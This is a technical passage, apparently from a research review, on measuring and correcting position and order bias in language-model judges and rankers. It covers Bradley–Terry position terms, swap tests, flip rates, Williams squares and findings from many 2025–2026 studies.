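With pairwise choices, a tester can include position in the statistical model. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise comparisons into one score per item. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength. If item i's score, q_i, is the logarithm of its strength, that chance is logistic(q_i − q_j), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Only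 differences between scores matter, so the tester has to fix the scale, for example by making the scores add up to zero.

Adding a position term k gives

P(i beats j when i is first) = logistic(q_i − q_j + k)

When j is first, k is subtracted instead of added. A positive k therefore favours the first item, and a negative k favours the second. Suppose i's score is 0.5 higher than j's and k is 0.8. The model picks i about 79% of the time when i is first and 43% of the time when i is second. The log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are 1.3 and −0.3. Half their sum is the difference in content score, 0.5, and half their difference is the position effect, 0.8.

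Testers who have the model's probabilities can also see the bias without fitting anything. In this example, the model gives i a 79% chance when i is first and j a 57% chance when j is first. Without position bias, the two would add up to 100% instead of 136%. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who can we trust?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to raw probabilities that break this rule can be a problem.

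### When position can be separated from quality

Whether the data can determine k depends on which items the tester compared and in which order. Suppose a tester compares two new chatbots, A and C, with two old ones, B and D, and always puts the new one first. If the judge picks the new chatbots more often, they may be better, or the judge may favour the first answer. Adding 0.8 to the scores of A and C and subtracting 0.8 from k leaves every predicted probability unchanged. This means k is not statistically identified, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

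According to *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), k is identified if and only if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items, and contain at least one loop with a nonzero total. A loop is a path through the comparisons that returns to its starting item. Its total is the sum of +1 for each step from the item that came first to the one that came second, and −1 for each step the other way. In the chatbot example, the only loop is A, B, C, D and back to A, which gives +1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so k is not identified.

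The shortest loop that works is a single pair shown in both orders, which has a total of 2. Three items compared in all three pairings also work, even if each pair appears in only one order, because three steps of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. But that design relies more heavily on the model being right. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because of their content, those preferences could be mistaken for position bias. Showing a pair in both orders avoids this problem because both comparisons use the same items.

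Even when k is identified, ignoring it can distort the scores if some items come first more often than others. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found this imbalance in data from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which language models judge chatbots' answers. Answers from claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and the reverse was true of llama-13b. Katoch and colleagues estimate k at −0.165 and conclude that the judges favoured the second answer. However, the 95% interval they print, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero, so the evidence for an overall preference is weaker than they suggest.

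Cai and colleagues tested the effect of imbalanced answer order more directly. They had 21 language models judge pairs of answers in both orders, then selected comparisons from five order-sensitive judges so that 95% were in one order and 5% were swapped. A fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits that included a position term for each judge remained stable.

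### Fifteen judges and a limit on correction

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, compared position bias with a preference for wordy answers, which is much harder to isolate. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. Some answers contained authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. Fifteen language models judged every pair of answers in both orders, for 870 comparisons per set.

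Because the data included both orders, the team could estimate k for each judge. Ten judges had a positive k and five had a negative one. The table shows eight of these judges, with k converted into the chance of picking the first of two equally good, equally wordy answers. The last column shows the share of the five best answers that a fit without terms for position or wordiness placed in its top five.

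| Judge | k | Chance of picking the first of two equals | Share of the five best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.84 | 30% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 51% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.36 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.42 | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.74 | 85% | 12% |

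A strong position bias did not always spoil the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first of two equal answers about four times in five, yet the simple fit still found all five best answers. The balanced design probably helped, since every answer came first as often as second, and these judges could distinguish good answers from bad ones. The Opus result comes from only one set of answers, so it is less certain than the others.

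The data could not separate quality from a bias towards wordiness, however, because each answer was either wordy or terse throughout. Xu and colleagues could raise the quality scores of all the wordy answers, lower the estimated bias by the same amount, and get identical predictions. On 48 sets of comparisons, they confirmed that changing the assumed bias did not affect how well the model could fit the data. Using 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two. In a "debiased" score computed from such data, the split between quality and wordiness comes from the program's starting assumptions.

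The team solved this by including a wordy and a terse version of the same content and giving both the same quality score. The data then contained clear evidence about the size of the bias, and larger sets contained more evidence.

The same argument applies to identifier bias. If project #7 is #7 in every comparison, its score includes any bias toward the number 7, and swapping the order can't separate that bias from preference for the project's content. The tester has to give the same project different numbers, just as Xu and colleagues gave the same content different wording. The q scores from a position-corrected Bradley–Terry model therefore include both preference for content and the effect of anything else that stays attached to an item.

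### Why averaging the two orders is not enough

A common correction for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the overall advantage of coming first, but *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also makes a judge seem less responsive to quality than it is. The paper's model gives each judge its own position term and sensitivity, which measures how strongly a difference in quality affects the judge's choices.

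Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is better by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the judge picks it about 94% of the time when it is first and 15% of the time when it is second. Averaged over both orders, the judge picks the better answer 54.6% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.18 instead of 0.5. For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality differences by about 1 − D², where D is the chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of picking the second. Here D is 0.8, so about 36% of the sensitivity remains.

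Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 18 judges that had compared answers from 45 models. They estimated each judge's position effect on one set of questions and its sensitivity on another, with and without a position term. They excluded three judges whose sensitivity was zero in at least one fit. For the other 15, the loss of sensitivity matched the formula closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the fit included position.

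Across four datasets with 65,208 judgements in total, adding position terms reduced the error in predicting new judgements by 14–23%. On three of the datasets, it also changed which judges a tester would drop when removing the three least sensitive. On MT-Bench, the fit without position terms ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding the terms reversed the two, and the order of all six chatbots then matched the order from human votes.

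A position term can't recover information that the judge's choices don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer more than 99% of the time when it judged each pair in both orders. Its estimated sensitivity was still zero after the correction, so its choices gave almost no information about which answers it preferred.

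## Shuffling lists of many items

A pair of items has only one position effect to estimate, the advantage of coming first, but in a longer list each place can have its own advantage. Reversing a list of n items moves the item in place p to place n + 1 − p, so it misses any bias that is symmetric about the middle of the list.

Suppose five items have content scores of 0.9 (A), 0.6 (B), 0 (C), 0.2 (D) and 0.8 (E), so content alone would rank them A, E, B, D, C. The model adds 2 points to whichever item is in the middle, 1 point to each item next to it, and nothing to the items at the ends.

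| List shown | Ranking returned |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (original) | C, B, D, A, E |
| E, D, C, B, A (reversed) | C, B, D, A, E |
| B, C, D, E, A | D, E, C, A, B |
| C, D, E, A, B | E, A, D, B, C |
| D, E, A, B, C | A, E, B, D, C |
| E, A, B, C, D | B, A, C, E, D |

The reversal test gives a tau of 1, the best possible result, even though the model always puts the middle item first. C has the lowest content score but ranks first in both runs because it stays in the middle when the list is reversed. The last four lists reveal the bias because they move other items into the middle.

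### What averaging the two orders removes

If b(p) is the advantage of place p, it can be split into two parts:

symmetric part = [b(p) + b(n + 1 − p)] / 2

antisymmetric part = [b(p) − b(n + 1 − p)] / 2

An item receives b(p) in one run and b(n + 1 − p) in the other. Averaging its two scores therefore cancels the antisymmetric part and leaves the symmetric part unchanged.

For example, the same model might also favour the top of the list, adding 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 points from the first place to the last. It would then rank the original list B, C, A, D, E and the reversed list C, E, D, B, A. Tau is −0.2, so the test detects a bias. But averaging the scores removes only the lean towards the top, which is the bias that the reversal could detect. The resulting ranking is C, B, D, A, E, the same one that the middle bias produced on its own.

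With two items, the symmetric part of the position effect adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't change the winner. Averaging the scores from a swapped pair therefore removes the whole effect of position on the comparison, while averaging over a longer list and its reversal can leave some of it.

Real models have biases with a symmetric part. *Ranked by Position* reports that, in the experiment that moved one film through a list, the best position, a little before the middle, and the worst differed by 3.09 ranks. Some models also favour the middle of three options when asked what they prefer, as a later section describes.

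### Rotations, balanced orders and random shuffles

The last four lists in the table are rotations, which move items from the top of the list to the bottom without otherwise changing the order. Together with the original, they put each item in each place exactly once, so every item receives the same total advantage from its position, whichever places the model favors. In the example, the average ranks over the five lists are 2.6 for A, 2.8 for E, 3.0 for B, 3.2 for D and 3.4 for C, which is the content order.

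However, rotations leave each item's neighbours almost unchanged. B comes directly after A in four of the five lists, so averaging does not remove whatever B gains or loses by following A.

An item's neighbours can affect how a model judges it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three language models accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. A small gap would appear even if neighbours had no influence, because an accepted proposal can't come up again and the remaining ones are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, that explains at most 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and found the same effect in all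 three judges. Neighbours may have a different influence when a model ranks a whole list, because it gives no verdicts along the way.

A Williams square, a design from 1949, is a set of lists in which each item appears once in every place and directly after each of the other items once. For four items, the lists are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. These squares exist for any even number of items and need no more prompts than rotating the list does.

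Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, describe another effect that rotations can't remove. Suppose A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Every rotation of A, B, C has two of these three pairs in the favored order, and every rotation of C, B, A has one. Averaging over the rotations of only one of these lists therefore keeps the effect, but averaging over the rotations of both cancels it.

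Yuan and Yuan compared several sets of orders on multiple-choice questions with six options. They averaged a model's answer probabilities over six orders and estimated how far the result was from the average over all 720 possible orders. The last two columns below give that error as a share of the variance that order causes in a single run.

| Orders shown | Prompts for n items | Advantages of places | Influence of neighbours | Left in Qwen3.8-27B | Left in Gemma-4-31B |
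|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reversed list | 2 | antisymmetric part cancels | same neighbours, opposite order | not tested alone | not tested alone |
| Random shuffles | any number | shrink gradually | shrinks gradually | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| All rotations | n | cancel | almost all stays | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Every second rotation, plus the reverse of each (even n) | n | cancel | mostly the same neighbours, in both orders | 5.9% | 7.4% |
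| Williams square (even n) | n | cancel | balanced for direct neighbours | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| All possible orders | n! | cancel | cancels | 0% | 0% |

The design in the fourth row is easy to build and does almost as well as the Williams square. With an odd number of items, n, it takes at least 2n prompts to put each item in each position equally often and include the reverse of every list.

The choice of orders also affects tests for bias, because measuring how much answers vary across rotations misses any effect that all the rotations share. Across the seven models that Yuan and Yuan tested, rotations picked up 86–95% of the variation due to order, compared with 91–98% for Williams squares. Williams squares improved accuracy over rotations by only 0.69 percentage points on average, a difference that missed the significance threshold the team had set in advance.

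Long lists have too many possible orders to test them all. Five items have 120 orders, but 24 items have about 6 × 10²³. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) explains that testers therefore use a sample of orders. The variance left after random shuffling is roughly inversely proportional to the number of shuffles, so six shuffles leave about a sixth of the variance from a single shuffle, and twenty leave about a twentieth.

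The Zurich team showed 180 simulated voters the same list. With only 12 more prompts, it could have balanced the order by showing each of 24 orderings to eight voters. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) uses this kind of design to study how models choose among ten approaches to therapy. Each model saw the options in the ten orders of a Williams square, three times per order. The repeats provide a baseline for how much its answers vary when the order stays the same.

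### Reversals and shuffles compared

Bito and colleagues used both reversals and shuffles in their 2025 study of film and book recommendations. They randomly shuffled each list several times, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank the items after each shuffle, and averaged tau over all pairs of the resulting rankings.

| List | Tau after reversal | Average tau between shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 films | 0.67 | 0.71 |
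| 20 films | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 30 films | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 10 books | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 20 books | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 30 books | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Comparing the two columns gives some information about the shape of the bias. A purely symmetric bias would lower tau between shuffles but leave it at 1 after reversal. A purely antisymmetric bias would lower tau more after reversal than between shuffles, because reversal moves each item to the position with the opposite advantage. Tau was lower after reversal in all six rows, which suggests that the antisymmetric part of this model's bias was larger than the symmetric part.

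The main experiments did not measure how much rankings vary when the same list is repeated, but a side experiment happened to. It used lists of ten films that alternated between popular and obscure titles, which the team did not shuffle because that would have destroyed the pattern. The model therefore ranked identical lists several times, and tau averaged 0.90. Reversing the lists lowered tau to 0.63. The rankings disagreed on 5% of pairs when the order stayed the same and on about 18% after reversal, so chance accounts for only a small part of the order effect.

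Bito and colleagues also tried asking the model for one favourite at a time and removing it from the list before asking again. For lists of 30 films, this raised tau after reversal from 0.47 to 0.69, but it took 30 prompts instead of one.

These are averages over many lists. A tester often has only one list, and comparing two orders of it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to other orders. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested two small open models on ranking 20-item lists, each shown in eight fixed orders. Each item kept its letter when it moved, and the models always chose the highest-scoring letter, so neither relabeling nor random sampling could explain changes in their answers.

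Du then checked whether lists that produced more disagreement between two orders also produced more disagreement among four other orders. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.28 across four combinations of model and dataset. Comparing four orders instead of two clearly improved the prediction in only one combination, where the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.42. A list whose ranking does not change after one reordering may therefore be no more stable than the rest.

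### Merging rankings from shuffled lists

Shuffling can also produce a better ranking. In 2023, Tang and colleagues shuffled each list 20 times, had a model rank every version, and chose the ranking that disagreed with the 20 results on the fewest pairs of items in total. The last step is the Kemeny–Young method, which political scientists also use to combine voters' rankings.

The team tested the method on sorting tasks with known answers. When GPT-3.5 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, tau with the correct order rose from 0.64 for a typical single run to 0.75 for the merged ranking. GPT-4's tau rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the much smaller Mistral-7B's from 0.35 to 0.53. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20. Raising the temperature to make the runs more varied didn't help.

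The biases also differed between models. When reordering search results, GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than pairs near either end, while GPT-4 most often reversed pairs near the end of the list.

Merging averages the rankings over many orders, so enough shuffles will produce a stable merged ranking even if the model's individual answers depend heavily on position. A stable merged ranking therefore doesn't show that the model has a stable opinion. For a preference study, the spread among the individual rankings is as important as the merged result.

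### Equal exposure with inconsistent preferences

A common test for position bias measures exposure, which is how often the item in each input position reaches the top of the model's ranking. With 25 items in random order, an unbiased model should put the item from any given input position in its top five 20% of the time. But a model that ranked the items at random would also pass this test.

Bito and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a real correction method, STELLA. It first estimates how a model's top choice depends on position, then uses those estimates to combine the choices from several shuffled lists. They tested it on three small open models with 20 shuffles of each list.

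STELLA made exposure more even across positions on the film lists where the team examined it. But the corrected rankings were close to unrelated to each other, with a tau of 0.06 to 0.13 across all models and datasets, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 without the correction. STELLA learns only from the model's top choice in each run, which may leave the order of the other items largely arbitrary.

The team also measured how much the chance of ranking one item above another changed when the two moved between the start, middle and end of the list. For Llama-3.2-3B on films, the average difference between the highest and lowest chance was 0.48 without correction and 0.83 with STELLA. The corrected preferences were also harder to fit into a single ranking. Even so, STELLA put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method, so better recommendations don't imply consistent preferences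 either.

Repeatedly choosing a favourite, removing it and reshuffling the rest gave much more consistent rankings, with a tau of 0.76 to 0.83. It needed 25 sequential prompts per list.

### Why order matters inside the model

Causal attention lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, so swapping two items changes which one the model processes with access to the other.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows how transformers can come to favour early items. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so an early token influences the tokens after it, and they pass on some of that influence in later layers. Position encoding works against this effect because it usually weakens links between distant tokens.

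*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for how each token's own information carries over from layer to layer. Together, these effects often produce a U-shaped pattern, in which both ends of the prompt have more influence than the middle. The theory's predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of tokens than those of two simpler versions. Because a U-shape is roughly symmetric, a reversal test is likely to underestimate this bias.

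Training data can add to position bias. Search systems usually sort passages before a language model reranks them, so relevant passages tend to be near the top. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* finds this imbalance in a commonly used training set. A model trained on it can learn to treat an early position as a sign of relevance. Shuffling the input lowered one such model's average score over ten search tasks from 51.6 to 49.8. The score of a version trained with passages in many different positions, and with extra weight on rare placements, fell only from 52.4 to 52.0.

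Input order is a useful hint in ordinary search. *ResRank* (2026) reports that its model did best with passages in the search engine's order, worse with a random order, and worst with the reverse. A list of city projects or possible outcomes usually has no such order, so relying on input order there can only mislead.

Better training data doesn't always remove the bias. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Learning from Emptiness* by giving a model a search query with a numbered list of empty passages. The passages have no content to compare, so any preference among the numbers has to come from position or label. The bias remained substantial in a 0.6-billion-parameter model even after they trained it on shuffled lists. Subtracting the measured preference from the model's probabilities improved its rankings and required one extra prompt, but the method can't separate the effects of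 position and label.

If causal attention and position encoding cause the problem, changing them should make a model less sensitive to order. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, tested this with InvariRank, which prevents items from drawing on one another and gives every item the same position relative to the user's history. They measured tau between rankings of differently ordered film lists:

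| Version of Llama-3.2-3B, trained to rank | Tau between orders |
|---|---|
| No changes to attention or positions | 0.89 |
| Shared positions only | 0.54 |
| Items can't draw on one another | 0.92 |
| Both changes | 0.99 |

The results support the explanation, but they don't fully support the team's claim that the attention change is the main driver. On its own, that change removed less than a third of the disagreement seen in the unchanged model. Most of the improvement came from combining it with shared positions. Shared positions alone increased the disagreement, but that version also ranked films poorly, so its low tau doesn't show that positions are unimportant.

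InvariRank's rankings are stable, but the model no longer compares the items as it processes them. It scores each one separately, and these scores may not match the choice it would make by comparing the items.

RoToR, a method from Yoon and colleagues, keeps the comparisons between items but assigns their internal positions by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, regardless of their order in the prompt. The model then passes any shuffling test, but an item could still benefit from its place in the fixed order. A tester could get much the same stability by alphabetising the list before every prompt. Perfect consistency across shuffles therefore does not prove that position has no effect.

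### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the experiments above used small or older models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares a broader range, from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

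| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models were generally less affected, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most of them. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Including five worked examples in the prompt could also make the effect much larger, with a gap of 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B when it answered directly.

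The gaps above come from models with extended reasoning turned off. With it on, DeepSeek-V3.2 performed almost equally well wherever the correct answer appeared. Based on two DeepSeek models, Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias.

The study measures accuracy on questions with right answers, not rankings by taste. A small gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a small position effect, because one option may have been far ahead on content. The same is true of a low number of flips. The same position effect could still decide between two projects that the model rates almost equally. Larger models and reasoning models may do better partly because they are more confident in their answers. The options were always labelled A to D from the top, so the gaps combine position bias with identifier bias.

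Results from ranking tasks are mixed. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, ranked the right musical product noticeably higher when it was listed first than when it was listed 10th or 20th. Among much newer models, *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) finds that shuffling search results lowered Perplexity Flash v1.2's ranking quality by 0.032 but did not lower GPT-6 Luna's. Gemini Decision 1's scores changed by at most 0.004 on three sets of queries. These results don't show how stable the newest models' rankings are when items are nearly tied, because the tasks have right answers and two different rankings can have the same quality score.

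## Swapping the order of two answers

Reversing a list of two items just swaps them, so the test needs only two prompts. Most of the evidence comes from language models that judge pairs of answers. The published results seem to contradict each other. One 2026 study finds that position bias has almost disappeared from current judges, while another finds a judge that picked the second answer in both orders on 794 pairs. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things and set different tasks.

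### Scoring a swapped pair

Call the answers A and B. In the first run (AB) the judge reads A and then B. In the second (BA) it reads B and then A, and nothing else in the prompt changes. If the judge has to pick a winner, there are four possible outcomes:

| Reply to AB | Reply to BA | Winners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | A and A | A wins |
| second | first | B and B | B wins |
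| first | first | A and B | flip, towards the first position |
| second | second | B and A | flip, towards the second position |

In the last two rows, the judge gives the same reply in both orders, which means it picked a different answer each time. Most prompts label the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in the order they appear, so the label as well as the position can cause these flips.

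If the judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places, the pair has no clear winner. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a tie, which gives each answer half a win. Testers who have the judge's probabilities can average them across the two orders instead. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer when A is first and 40% when A is second, the verdict changes, but the average of 65% still favours A.

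Some prompts also let the judge declare a tie, so it may pick A in one order and call a tie in the other. Shi and colleagues count such a pair as inconsistent, just like a full reversal. It is not a flip under the stricter definition used here, because the judge never picked B. Inconsistency rates from prompts with and without ties are therefore not directly comparable.

### Lean and flip rate

Suppose the judge picks the first answer in both orders on a share *a* of the pairs, and the second answer in both orders on a share *b*. Then

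flip rate = a + b

lean = (a − b) / 2

The lean is the difference between 50% and how often the judge picks the first answer, averaged over both orders. Here are three imaginary judges, each tested on 100 pairs:

| Judge | Same winner | First both times | Second both times | Flip rate | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | +10 points |
| Q | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| R | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 0 |

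Judge R favors neither position overall, but it changes its verdict on 40 pairs when the answers are swapped. A tester who looked only at overall position preference would rate R better than judge P, which changes its verdict half as often.

Flips can cancel out like this if the effect of order varies from pair to pair. Shi and colleagues found that the same judge could favour different positions on different tasks. A judge that favours the first answer on coding questions and the second on essays may show almost no bias on average.

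Chance also produces flips without a lean. If a judge ignores order but picks A only 90% of the time in either position, its two verdicts will differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of such pairs. Half of these flips will go towards the first position and half towards the second. Chance raises the flip rate but leaves the lean at zero on average, so the flip rate is the measure that needs a repeat baseline.

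The formulas also provide a check on published figures, because the lean can never be more than half the flip rate when a judge must pick a winner.

### The repeat baseline in practice

In *JEV versus LLMs*, an October 2026 replication of seven political science studies, Denney and DiGiuseppe ran a swap test on two of the studies. They tested JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In one study, JEV compared about 28,000 pairs of survey respondents' explanations of how interest rates are set and judged which showed more knowledge. In the other, it compared about 30,000 pairs of predictions about a breach of the US debt ceiling and judged which expressed more uncertainty. JEV judged each pair in both orders.

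The flip rates were nearly the same, at 8.8% and 8.5%, but the leans differed. On interest rates, the probabilities leaned towards the second statement by 0.036, while on the debt ceiling they leaned towards the first by only 0.003. The flips in the debt ceiling study must have largely cancelled out. TypeSafe reports that JEV tends to favour the first option, the opposite of the interest rate result, so the direction seems to depend on the question.

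Denney and DiGiuseppe also sent 493 requests a second time, unchanged. JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of them and changed its verdict on about seven pairs. Chance therefore explains roughly 1.4 percentage points of the 8.8% flip rate, and order explains most of the rest. If 8% of the verdicts had changed on repetition, the same flip rate would have been almost no evidence of position bias.

The flips had little effect on the final scale. Each response took part in at least 20 comparisons, and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

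In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measure "excess", the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change when the same prompt is sent again. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each changed about 9% of their verdicts when the prompt was repeated. Without the subtraction, a swap test would count all of these changes as position bias. The subtraction slightly understates the bias of a noisy judge, because a random change sometimes undoes a change caused by order.

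A baseline from repeated runs has to keep the order of the answers fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair. But Yagubyan randomised the order from run to run, so this figure combines random variation with the effect of position.

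In the study, verdicts were much less stable for some pairs than for others. For half the pairs, no more than about 5% of verdicts went against the majority, but for eight of the 29 pairs, more than 20% did. A baseline measured on easy pairs would be much too low for close ones, so testers should measure it by repeating the same pairs they swap.

### Early results

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues included a deliberately hard swap test in their 2023 paper introducing MT-Bench. They ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question to generate two similar answers, then had several language models compare the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. An early version of Claude favoured whichever came first on 75%.

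*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports the other well-known early result. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 models to label which of two responses was better, and trained new models on those labels. The large PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the smallest model's verdicts depended heavily on position. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities to reduce the bias in the training labels.

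### Three studies from 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026, all at temperature 0. They measured each judge's position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts won by the first answer. On MT-Bench, this bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows nine of these judges. Test–retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated runs agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

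| Judge | Reported bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 0.959 | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 0.935 | 16.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 | 10.5% | 81.2% |
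| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 0.917 | 12.1% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 0.916 | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 | 2.0% | 96.4% |

The models in the top two rows have almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench, but their flips have very different causes. Qwen 3 8B hardly ever changes its verdict when a comparison is repeated in the same order, so nearly all its flips come from the order swap. MiniMax M2.7's reliability of 0.888 means that two identical runs disagree on roughly 6 or 7% of pairs, so chance could account for about a third of its flips. Qwen's near-perfect consistency doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also be perfectly consistent.

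Lukassen and colleagues compared older and newer judge models on the same 439 pairs of answers. For the two judges from 2024, swapping the answers changed verdicts more often than the repeat baseline, by 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference was at most 6 points.

The team also tested eight "typed decision models", which, like JEV, return probabilities instead of text. All eight showed position bias, with an excess of 8 points for JEV and 24 for the worst. In every prompt, the team had told the judges to ignore the order of the answers.

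Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare summaries of news articles and reply with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. Their main experiments use 1,000 pairs. If the comparison of judges used the same set, the results were:

| Judge | First both times | Second both times | Winner in one order, tie in the other | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
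| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 671 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 858 |

On 79% of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary was shown second, even after the order was swapped. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model with a position term for each judge, similar to the position-corrected Bradley–Terry model described earlier. They estimated that if Haiku had to choose between two equally good summaries, it would pick the first about 1% of the time.

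### Order effects when a judge sees one answer

Showing the judge one answer at a time removes answer order from the prompt, but the prompt can still contain another ordered list. In rubric scoring, the prompt describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge picks the description that best fits the answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated this as a multiple-choice question and rotated the order of the score descriptions, testing six open models on four datasets.

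Every score appeared equally often in every place in the list, so a model unaffected by order would pick each place 20% of the time. When Gemma-3-27B scored summaries, it picked the last description 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first instead, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each place about equally often.

Changing the order of the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts. Each prompt had only a few answers, and many probably had close scores, so a small change in scores could easily change the winner. Swapping the order of the answers could not have revealed this bias, because the judge saw each answer separately.

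The solution takes little compute. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three rubric orders improved agreement with human scores about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

### Why the results disagree

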